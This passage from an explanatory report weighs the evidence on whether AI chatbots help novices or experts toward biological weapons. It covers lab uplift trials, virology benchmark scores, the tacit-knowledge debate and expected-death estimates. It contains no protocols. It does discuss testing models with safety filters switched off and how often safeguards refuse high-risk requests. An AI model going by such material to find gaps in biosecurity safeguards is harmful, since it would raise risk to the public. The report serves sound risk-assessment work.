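The 41% needs more careful interpretation, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper figure. People who found the right combination may have been more capable in general, so the others might have done worse at the bench even with a correct plan. Counting only the last attempt could also inflate the figure, because someone who began with the right combination, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong one would count as a planning failure. And 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so lack of skill could account for many of the failures.

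The published recoding covers only the chatbot group. People in the internet group may have chosen wrong combinations just as often, and their overall success rate in cloning was about the same. The reanalysis can help explain why people with chatbots failed, but it can't give a new estimate of uplift without a matching count for the internet group.

The trial can give a rough idea of how many more people might have succeeded with better advice. If perfect advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That is 32% of the chatbot group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is close to a best case for the chatbots, and it covers one task out of three. No one knows how many of those extra people would also have produced the virus.

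### Would newer models do better?

The models in the trial are now more than fifteen months and several generations old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that derailed participants and handle badly written questions better, so they suggest that a future trial could find more uplift.

That is plausible, but the finding is about the accuracy of advice and doesn't come from a new trial with people. Better advice removes one reason for failure but not others, such as poor technique. SecureBio researchers had also taken a side on the wider question shortly before, when Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a safeguard. Mak also worked on the reanalysis. That earlier position is no reason to doubt the notebook counts,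 which other researchers could check if they had access to the notebooks.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can design complete cloning experiments, gives some reason for caution about how far the advice has improved. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. It passed 27% of the time when asked to develop full protocols, and even with ten attempts at each task it left 14 of 50 unsolved. The failures rarely came from missing basic knowledge. Many were near misses, with mistakes that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch.

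The two findings are compatible because a model can reliably choose the right pieces from a short list and still be unreliable at designing a whole experiment, which is a much larger job. But near misses are a particular problem for novices, who are the least likely to spot them. So far, some evidence supports the claim that the trial failed to find uplift because its models were too old, but it covers only one part of one task. Testing the rest would require another trial with people.

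### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics accept the result but think Active Site asked the wrong question. One of them argues that experts will benefit from a better model before novices do. If so, a developer who waited for signs of uplift among novices could keep releasing stronger models while people with some training were already getting dangerous help. Some past attackers also had scientific training. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and the likely culprit in the 2001 letter attacks in the United States was a senior biodefence researcher.

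One commenter replied that novices far outnumber experts, and offered a deliberately crude model in which one person in a million would want to commit mass murder. That gives 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. On those numbers, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal risk, which would not be absurd if a novice's chance is close to zero. The critic answered that the point was also about timing, not only numbers, and that each expert attempt would probably do more harm.

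The trial can't settle this dispute. Hong and colleagues checked whether chatbots helped people with more biology experience more than others, and found no clear difference. But they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and only among participants who averaged about 5 out of 30 points on a survey of biology experience. The result is therefore little evidence of how much chatbots would help a graduate student, and none of how much they would help a virologist.

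Written tests provide some evidence about experts. In an exercise with 33 biologists that Anthropic reported in 2026, those with a model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experienced people. The critic suggests comparing each expert's performance on one task with a chatbot and a matched task without it, with half doing the chatbot task first. This would deal with the wide differences in skill between experts. But people who started with the chatbot would remember what they learned from it, which would shrink the measured uplift.

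On balance, the critics have a good case for adding trials with experts but a weaker one for dropping trials with novices. If a model allowed many untrained people to do this work, the risk would change in a way that studies of experts could not detect.

### What a repeat would need

Righetti, a co-author of the trial, warns in the METR essay that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate what models can do in the real world. One reason trials might underestimate it is that participants lack practice with chatbots. In this trial, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an experiment can help a model identify what went wrong. Another possible reason is that people may take months after a model's release to build tools that make it more useful.

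Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the chatbots and whether they managed to grow cells, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable link. Scores on a reasoning test did predict success.

The trial might also overestimate real-world effects. Participants worked in a fully stocked laboratory and could tackle the tasks separately, without joining them into a single project. The chatbots had no safety filters. These conditions make success easier for everyone or remove obstacles that ordinary chatbot users would face. Their net effect on the difference between the groups is unclear.

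Righetti still thinks the result should lower most people's estimate of the risk from the models of that time, and forecasts collected before the trial help explain why. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the outcome. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would finish. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, at 30% and 40%. The forecasters overestimated both what novices could do without chatbots and how much chatbots would add.

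After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it, and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change that seems about right for a trial this imprecise.

Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to keep up with new models, with quicker benchmark tests at each release. This would work only where a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which rules out open-weight models. Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them. Righetti says a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger constraint than money. Setting up the first trial took four people more than a year.

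Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the trial, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a repeat or a reply to the reanalysis. A second trial of the same size would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, which Righetti gives as an example of a result that would matter for policy. But the median forecast for a repeat with 2026 models is that only 7% of the chatbot group will finish. If that is right, a second trial with 153 people would very probably produce another null result and leave the dispute over its meaning unresolved.

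## Is outscoring virologists on a test evidence of uplift?

In April 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a test of practical virology on which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the virologists who took it. The result is good evidence that the model had knowledge a laboratory worker could use. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody took the test with the model's help. A later study showed how much of that knowledge novices could get from chatbots, by having them answer some of the same questions with and without one.

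### How the test worked

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions. Each describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

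SecureBio recruited many of its virologists at an academic conference. They needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged almost six, so "expert" could include a doctoral student as well as a senior scientist.

For the human baseline, virologists answered questions on the methods they said they knew best. None had written or reviewed the questions they received, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published with the test. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except chatbots and colleagues.

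Each question came with four to ten statements, and the person or model got credit only for picking all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone guessing at random would be right about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models do worse in this format than when they write out an answer in full.

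### What "94%" means

The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. To get the 94%, SecureBio compared o3 with one virologist at a time, using only the questions that person had answered. The model came out ahead of 94% of them. (AI Frontiers puts it in the 95th percentile.)

The figure therefore shows how many of the virologists o3 outscored. It is easily mistaken for o3's own score, but o3 got more than half of the questions wrong. The figure also covers only the virologists SecureBio recruited, not virologists in general, and it doesn't show how o3 would compare with several virologists working together.

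The gap between 22% and 44% looks enormous, but all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates small differences. Suppose every question had seven statements and each judgement were independent of the others. Someone who judged 81% of statements correctly would then score about 22%, while someone who judged 89% correctly would score about 44%. The real test is messier than that, so these are not estimates of anyone's accuracy. They do show that a doubled score needn't mean doubled knowledge. (There is a case for strict scoring all the same, since one wrong belief can ruin an experiment.)

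The result also depends on the answer key, in which SecureBio describes each correct answer as the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio interprets the result as a "wisdom of the crowd" effect. Models have learned from what hundreds of specialists wrote, so they are good at predicting what specialists would agree on, while any one specialist is surprisingly bad at it. This seems the most likely explanation. But some of the virologists' low score may come from questions on which competent people disagree, and SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently rejected the official answer.

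### Newer models

In 2025, o3 was a frontier model, but it is now several generations old. SecureBio has kept running the test, and its published scores show how well models performed by mid-2026.

| Model | Tested or reported | Score | Share of virologists beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 2025 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
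| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | June 2026 | About 54% | All |

SecureBio reported in its assessment of GPT-5.5 that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every virologist. The 54% score comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI and its rivals have since released stronger models, so 54% is unlikely to be the best score today.

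Once a model has beaten everyone, the last column can't show further progress. The score still can, but it becomes harder to interpret, because when a model that outperforms every available expert gives a different answer from the one experts wrote, it isn't obvious which is wrong. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, from July 2026, lists measuring such models among the field's most pressing neglected problems.

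SecureBio tested both GPT models with OpenAI's external biology filters switched off. That is the right way to find out what a model knows, but the public may not be able to get the same answers. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards after its limited release, the model refused 66% of high-risk requests and answered 99% of safe ones.

### Why troubleshooting knowledge matters

SecureBio designed its test to measure some of the tacit knowledge that sceptics of uplift had often cited as a barrier, the kind researchers pass on in lab meetings and hallway conversations. If a model can supply that knowledge in writing, at least part of the barrier is weaker than people thought.

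Ho and Berg considered the virology test much more informative about risk than the two other biology tests that developers used most. In part of one, models had to find errors that the test's writers had inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. The other often resembled a science quiz. Ho and Berg thought that beating experts on the virology test lent "special credibility" to the idea of important uplift for amateurs, but they remained sceptical of inferring uplift from this kind of question at all.

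One objection is that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask such questions. SecureBio replies that manuals, tutorials and the chatbots themselves can get a novice far enough to get stuck, and that the test covers the problems virologists don't expect people to solve without experienced help. That is plausible, but the test doesn't check it. Every question gives the model a clear description of the problem, written by an expert and edited by others, whereas a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter, and describe them.

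Written questions can't test the physical skill that comes with practice, which Ho and Berg distinguish from knowledge that is merely hard to find in writing. They don't think physical skill settles the argument, because virologists discussing these risks don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. One of those obstacles is getting access to a suitable laboratory, which the test doesn't cover either. Hong and colleagues, whose laboratory trial found no significant increase in how many participants finished, warn that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help with physical work.

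AI Frontiers makes a much bigger claim, that public virology chatbots increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". It argues that only a few hundred people from top virology programmes used to have these skills, while hundreds of millions of people can now get them from a chatbot. The argument assumes that users can actually do what the model can, and that a lack of this knowledge was what had been stopping them, but the test does not establish either.

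### Virologists without their colleagues

The baseline may also understate what virologists can do. By SecureBio's own account, a researcher whose experiment has failed normally shows pictures and notebook pages to several colleagues, some with decades of experience in the technique. The virologists who took the test had to work alone and had half an hour at most, while the model they were compared with had been trained on the writing of an entire field.

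The comparison is still useful, because someone planning an attack may also have no colleagues to consult, and a chatbot that outperforms a lone virologist could be valuable to that person. It is less relevant to an organised group with its own specialists. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has funded SecureBio to compare models with experts working as a group, which would show how much of o3's lead came from the virologists working alone.

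SecureBio also asked some of its virologists whether a model that good would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains. But all of them said they were not using chatbots in their work at the time, so their expectations were not based on their own experience.

### What happened when novices had the models

The February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, tested people using models rather than models alone. It covered eight sets of biology problems, including 60 questions from the virology test. Participants with models could choose among several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

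The 57 participants were in two groups. Ten had no science career and came from subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered the written questions, alternating between working with chatbots and with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on long computer-based tasks, usually one each, and stayed in one condition throughout. The 13-hour limit applied to a single task in this second group. The limit for a question from the virology test was an hour and a half.

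On the virology questions, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with chatbots. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. Chatbots helped on seven of the eight problem sets.

Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The overall gain of 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is larger because it is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), which always exceeds the ratio of success rates when accuracy improves. The effect is still very large, and the whole interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

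The exception was a long virology task, where the internet group scored 58.2% and the chatbot group 53.4%, a difference that wasn't significant. Everyone received the key research paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the chatbots' advantage, because participants had to understand the paper but didn't have to find it. If so, some of the uplift elsewhere came from locating the right source. But the task also had other problems, including an instruction accidentally left out of the participants' version, so its result is weak evidence.

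### Did novices beat the experts?

Novices using chatbots outscored experts on three of the four problem sets with an expert baseline. They scored 27.7% on the virology questions, against the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% on the pathogen questions, against 31.0%. The experts scored higher on a test of general molecular biology methods, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

The comparisons between novices and experts are much weaker than those between novices with and without chatbots, because the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, at least three times as long as the experts. Extra time alone clearly didn't raise novices to the experts' level, since the internet group had the same 90 minutes and scored 5.1%. But nobody knows what the experts would have scored with another hour.

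The virology lead is also too small to be reliable. Two participants attempted each of the 60 questions. Even if all 120 answers had come from people with chatbots, the margin of error on 27.7% would be about eight points either way, which is larger than the 5.5-point lead. With only ten people, the margin is wider still. A fair summary is that chatbots made a remarkable difference on a written test, bringing novices from close to guesswork up to about the level of a virologist working quickly and alone.

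Zhang and colleagues also drew attention to safeguards, saying in their abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting the information they needed. That figure is the share of participants whose written comments gave no indication of difficulty, as labelled by an AI model. The suggested prompts for those comments didn't mention refusals. The model also labelled 22% of participants in the condition without chatbots as having described chatbot refusals, which suggests that its labels weren't very accurate. The result is consistent with weak safeguards in mid-2025, but it is poor evidence of exactly how weak they were.

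### Models that did better alone

On most of the problem sets, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using models. On the molecular biology test, for example, the model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%.

On the virology questions, access to a choice of models, including o3, raised novices' scores from 5.1% to 27.7%. That is about three-fifths of the way to the roughly 44% a novice could have expected by simply submitting o3's answers. The comparison is approximate because o3 took the whole test and the novices only part of it. Some of the novices already had experience testing language models or writing prompts.

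Treating the models' scores as the novices' own would therefore have overstated how well the novices performed. They had to decide which model to believe, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Most tried to check the answers, but those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

That last finding means the gap could close without any improvement in the models. Users could learn to trust them more, or a developer could build a tool that compares several answers automatically. The novices' score is therefore not an upper limit on what people could get from the models of mid-2025. The score of a model working alone isn't a strict limit either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only 18 questions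 and a few participants had found some of them posted online.

Copying the model's answer also works much better on a test than at the bench, where people have to judge for themselves whether the advice or their own work was at fault when an experiment fails. A wrong answer there can waste weeks of work, while a test-taker would lose only one question. People's confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. When participants said they were 100% sure, those with chatbots were right about 45% of the time, and those with only the internet were right about 35% of the time.

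### From a score to a risk

These disputes conflate four questions. The virology test answers the first, whether a model can give accurate information about the material. The test showed that o3 could, and the evidence is stronger for its successors. The novice study answers the second, whether the model helps a person do the task, but only for tasks on a computer. Neither can answer the other two questions, which are whether that help would contribute to a completed harmful act and how much the total risk changes.

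*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review covering hundreds of papers, is mainly about the gap between what such tests measure and real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. Estimating real-world risk also requires facts about would-be attackers and the obstacles they face, which more realistic test questions would not supply. SecureBio agrees that there is a gap, and in its review of 2025 called it "an open question" how scores translate into changes in real-world risk.

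Laboratory trials may help make test scores better evidence of uplift. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks tests below trials as evidence but proposes using trials to work out which test questions matter. Researchers would search a trial's records for points where a model's advice misled people, then check whether the same model fails test questions about the same method. If newer models get those questions right, and people using those models also do better in a later trial, the questions could serve as a cheap substitute for some future trials. Vaccine researchers similarly use blood tests to predict whether a vaccine will protect people.

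Choosing the questions will take some care, because models now score about the same on many existing ones. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks. Researchers believe these tasks are relevant to real-world risk, but this has not been tested. Testing it would take at least two large laboratory trials with different generations of models, and so far there has been one.

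## Why do biosecurity practitioners and AI safety researchers read the evidence differently?

Biosecurity practitioners and AI safety researchers read the evidence differently mainly because they disagree about matters that no uplift study has measured. People who accept that chatbots make novices far better at answering virology questions may still disagree about whether the remaining laboratory skills take weeks or years to learn. They may also disagree about whether the likely attacker is a novice or a trained biologist, and whether to judge today's models or the ones expected next. Other disagreements concern how to weigh a small chance of enormous harm and which side has to prove its case.

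People who have studied weapons programmes or worked in biological defence tend to find the evidence less worrying than AI safety researchers do, though there are many exceptions.

### What past weapons programmes are said to show

The argument from tacit knowledge predates chatbots. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, set it out in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she explains that policymakers reasoned from nuclear weapons, where the material is hard to get. Because biological materials and equipment are sold commercially, policymakers concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make. Her interviewees described a different obstacle, expertise specific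 to weapons that even excellent civilian scientists lacked.

When the Soviet Union opened a centre called Vector in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists train them. The virologists still needed about five years to learn the work. Veterans of the American weapons programme, who had started with nobody to learn from, told her they had needed about two decades. By her count, only those two countries ever succeeded, and their success was limited.

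Ouagrham-Gormley's article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a more direct test of whether written instructions are enough. A Russian institute sent detailed protocols and samples for a weapon it had designed to a production site in Kazakhstan. The staff there couldn't make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took another three years. Ouagrham-Gormley expects a chatbot's instructions to be insufficient too, because they are also written protocols and a novice can't tell when they are wrong.

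Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, also points to the role of tacit knowledge in past bioweapons programmes in *AI and bio threat assessments*. She accepts that AI could become a concern for bioweapons but thinks the possibility "remains distant".

These cases are good evidence that a protocol doesn't transfer easily from one group to another, but weaker evidence about what a small group with a chatbot could do today. Both governments wanted reliable weapons they could make in quantity, which is a much higher standard than causing some harm. The Soviet programme ended in the early 1990s, and kits and video tutorials have since simplified a lot of routine laboratory work. The Kazakh case can also support concerns about AI assistance, because the staff lacked, among other things, an expert who could answer questions on the spot, and a chatbot might fill some of that role.

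The interviews also need careful interpretation. One Russian scientist first told Ouagrham-Gormley that a terrorist group could easily make such a weapon, then changed his mind when she asked him to go through the work stage by stage. That suggests experts' first answers understate the difficulty, although anyone asked to think through the obstacles will usually find some.

### SecureBio's reply

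In October 2026, Jia and colleagues responded to this literature on behalf of SecureBio. They accept that tacit knowledge exists but object to treating it as a single barrier. Someone who can't use a pipette lacks tacit knowledge, and so does someone who can't work out why an experiment failed in a way nobody has documented, but practice will fix the pipetting within weeks. Jia and colleagues therefore rank skills by how long they take to learn.

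| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues concede that novices' lack of expert judgement is a real barrier. But they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that many people have them. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living organisms.

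Those figures show that people learn the skills readily when they have teachers and a working laboratory, which someone working in secret would probably lack. SecureBio's scientists also estimated the learning times rather than measuring them. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 offers a partial check. Most of the novices learned to pipette and to grow cells, but very few completed all three core tasks. This suggests that single skills come quickly, as SecureBio says, but that combining them is much harder.

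The remaining dispute is whether the easiest dangerous route requires people to adapt a protocol to local conditions. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such adaptation is always necessary, and according to SecureBio's own table, it takes months to years to learn. Settling this in public would be hard because someone would have to describe the route.

SecureBio's argument also poses a problem for anyone who uses it to show that AI is dangerous, because if basic skills were never much of a barrier, chatbots can't add much risk by teaching them. The argument raises the estimate of how many people could already do harm without AI. To show that AI greatly increases the risk, SecureBio would need evidence that AI helps with the harder skills or with something else, such as planning. Jia and colleagues left the effect of AI to a later article.

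### Several meanings of "tacit"

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "tacit knowledge", which covers several kinds of knowledge. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) applied an older division of these kinds to AI. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like the feel of a pipette. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down but usually isn't, like the small changes that make a protocol work. Communal knowledge comes from combining different areas of expertise. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to have little effect on somatic knowledge but thought they might make up for a lack of weak tacit and communal knowledge.

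Ouagrham-Gormley also writes about communal knowledge, but she means knowledge that a team creates by working together and largely loses when it splits up. A model trained on the literature of many fields might well supply the kind of knowledge Sandbrink had in mind, but it can't have learned what a team never wrote down.

AI developers have mostly tested knowledge that people can put into words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice "tacit knowledge" test whose answers should be obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience. All the models OpenAI tested beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile of those with doctorates, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. A sceptic can accept these scores and still say that the test left out the knowledge that matters, because anything with a multiple-choice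 answer can be written down.

In reply, Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggests in Transformer's February 2026 overview, *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that people call such knowledge tacit because they can't keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. That would explain why models do so well on troubleshooting questions, but it doesn't explain how a novice would acquire the physical skills.

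### Evidence for the whole chain

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published evidence and concluded that it did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. They looked separately at chatbots and at specialised AI tools for designing biological molecules. For chatbots, they argued that access to information is only an early stage in a long process that also includes getting materials, making the agent and releasing it. No study had tested whether better information makes success at the later stages more likely.

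They wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain, to pay more attention to models built for biology than to general chatbots, and, before governments required particular tests, to work out precisely how harm would happen. Ouagrham-Gormley similarly complains that assessments stop at the first stage of development and ignore the work of fitting the stages together.

The point about the chain still holds, but the conclusion about information was too strong even in 2024. Peppin and colleagues wrote that chatbots did "not meaningfully increase the risk" compared with internet access. They relied largely on the RAND and OpenAI trials, which were too small to rule out a moderate effect. In one table of their review, they state that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but they also list the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

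The newest chatbot that Peppin and colleagues covered in their review was Claude 3, from early 2024, and they allowed that later models might be different. Chatbots from mid-2025 helped novices so much with written biology questions that the review is no longer good evidence that chatbots add nothing to a search engine.

That concession leaves open how much to rely on the trend. AI safety researchers often argue that a reassuring result about an old model is of little use when a new model is months away. Sceptics answer that people have predicted since the 1980s that one technology after another would make biological weapons easy. Forecasters' record so far partly supports both sides. Experts expected that models would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but o3 did so by April 2025. Forecasters also expected chatbots to help novices in the laboratory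 far more than they did that summer.

### Does anyone want to do this?

Al Mauroni, a policy analyst with 40 years' experience of US military chemical and biological defence, thinks the debate should start with who would want to use a biological weapon and why. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni asks why an angry loner would attempt a difficult biological weapon when guns are easy to buy, why a state would need a novel agent when older ones would do, and which existing terrorist group has plans for a biological weapon. Mauroni also argues that money spent on this remote possibility would do more good against natural pandemics.

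Mauroni borrows a list of requirements from a 2005 study by the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg: an attacker would have to obtain the right strain, handle it, grow it properly, store it, produce enough of it, and spread it. Mauroni grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with everything except obtaining the strain and spreading it. This concedes more than the article's tone suggests, since most of the tacit-knowledge debate is about growing and handling organisms.

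The historical record supports Mauroni's point about motive, since skill alone doesn't make people attempt biological attacks. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet such attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told the magazine that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history.

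But few people have tried to make biological weapons, perhaps partly because success looked so unlikely. If so, more would try if AI made success easier. Some people have also shown signs of interest. Katelyn Jetelina, an epidemiologist, reports in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that Anthropic published five cases of people using its Claude model for work related to biological weapons, one of them possibly linked to a state or military research group. Anthropic banned the accounts. The cases don't show how many of those users meant to attack anyone, or whether any could have.

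In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that scenarios about AI may be valid but should not displace known threats until someone has produced a proper threat assessment. They worry that the United States is spreading the same money over a growing list of hypothetical weapons while closing the offices that understood the real ones. This is a good argument against moving money from existing defences, but a weaker one against asking an AI company to pay for safeguards on its own product, because that takes nothing from the defence budget.

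### Turning capability into expected deaths

Another approach is to accept that proof may never come and to estimate the risk anyway. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people builds a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The report comes from GovAI, the research group whose earlier paper on open models had drawn the citation audit of 2023. For each type of person, the calculation is

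people of that type × share able to make the virus × share able to get past practical obstacles × share who would try that year × chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic.

For people with doctorates in laboratory biology working without AI help, Righetti's central estimates are 150,000 people, 20%, 67%, 0.3 in a million, and 20%. Multiplying these gives about a 0.12% chance of an epidemic each year. Including everyone else brings the total to about 0.15%.

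Righetti then imagines a future model that passes two tests. It raises the share of science graduates who can make the virus from about 1% to 11%, and helps them write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory. The annual risk rises to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. (This is an average over possible outcomes, and in most years nobody would die.) At $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths equal a loss of about $100 billion a year.

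In Righetti's calculation, whether novices or experts pose the greater risk depends on how capable the models are. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers. Righetti's figures support that view for the situation without AI, in which people with doctorates account for more than two-thirds of the risk. In the scenario with the powerful model, the share from people with doctorates falls to about a fifth, because there are so many more people without them.

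Righetti's risk estimate also depends heavily on guesses about motive. Righetti assumes that if AI made success more likely, science graduates and other non-specialists would be about twice as willing to try. Without that assumption, which accounts for nearly half of the increase, the risk in the scenario would be roughly 0.7% to 0.8%. Righetti lists the rate at which people become willing to attack among the weakest parts of the evidence.

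Righetti gives 90% ranges of 146 to 35,000 expected deaths a year without AI help and 1,200 to 305,000 with it. The headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are the medians of simulations. Because the results are so lopsided, the average is well above the median, probably several times as high. The average is the right figure for weighing a small chance of a huge loss, so the headline figures understate the expected harm on Righetti's own assumptions. Those assumptions could easily be wrong in either direction.

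Eleven reviewers, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, gave similar medians. But they had read Righetti's reasoning first, which makes their agreement less impressive, and some of their individual ranges didn't overlap.

In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters to forecast the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates.

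| Forecast | Assumed AI capability | Annual risk without it | Annual risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 10 more science graduates in every 100 can make the virus, with satisfactory attack plans | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues | Matches a top team of virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
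| The same experts | Half of non-experts can make a specified virus | 0.3% | 1.25% |

The last two rows are a reason not to take the exact figures too seriously. The median expert gave a slightly higher risk for a good test score than for half of all non-experts being able to make a virus, even though making a virus is far closer to causing an epidemic.

In 2025, o3 met the condition in the test-score forecast. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had already risen fivefold. But when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel later that year, the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The definitions differed slightly, so the surveys aren't directly comparable, but people may overestimate how worried they will be once a model passes a given test.

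The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the 1.25% in the last row would fall to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safety training and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### The same uplift, different policies

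Suppose two readers accept that a new model makes novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and that this doubles the risk of a catastrophic outbreak, as the later panel roughly forecast. They disagree only about the risk before the doubling, which the sceptical reader puts at 0.005% a year and the worried reader at 1%. These figures are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the panel's forecasts.

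Both readers also accept Righetti's averages of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and $8.75 million per life. They consider a hypothetical safeguard that would cost society $10 billion a year and remove half of the added risk.

| | Sceptical reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before the new model | 0.005% a year | 1% a year |
| Added risk | 0.005 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
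| Added expected deaths | 125 a year | 25,000 a year |
| Value of removing half the added risk | About $0.5 billion a year | About $109 billion a year |

The worried reader should support the safeguard and the sceptical reader should oppose it. Another uplift trial wouldn't resolve their disagreement over it, because they already agree about uplift. If the safeguard cost only $100 million a year, both should support it.

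Righetti takes a position between them, concluding that the risk in the scenario "demands action, but not overreaction". Righetti recommends targeted safeguards and compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

### Where the two camps break down

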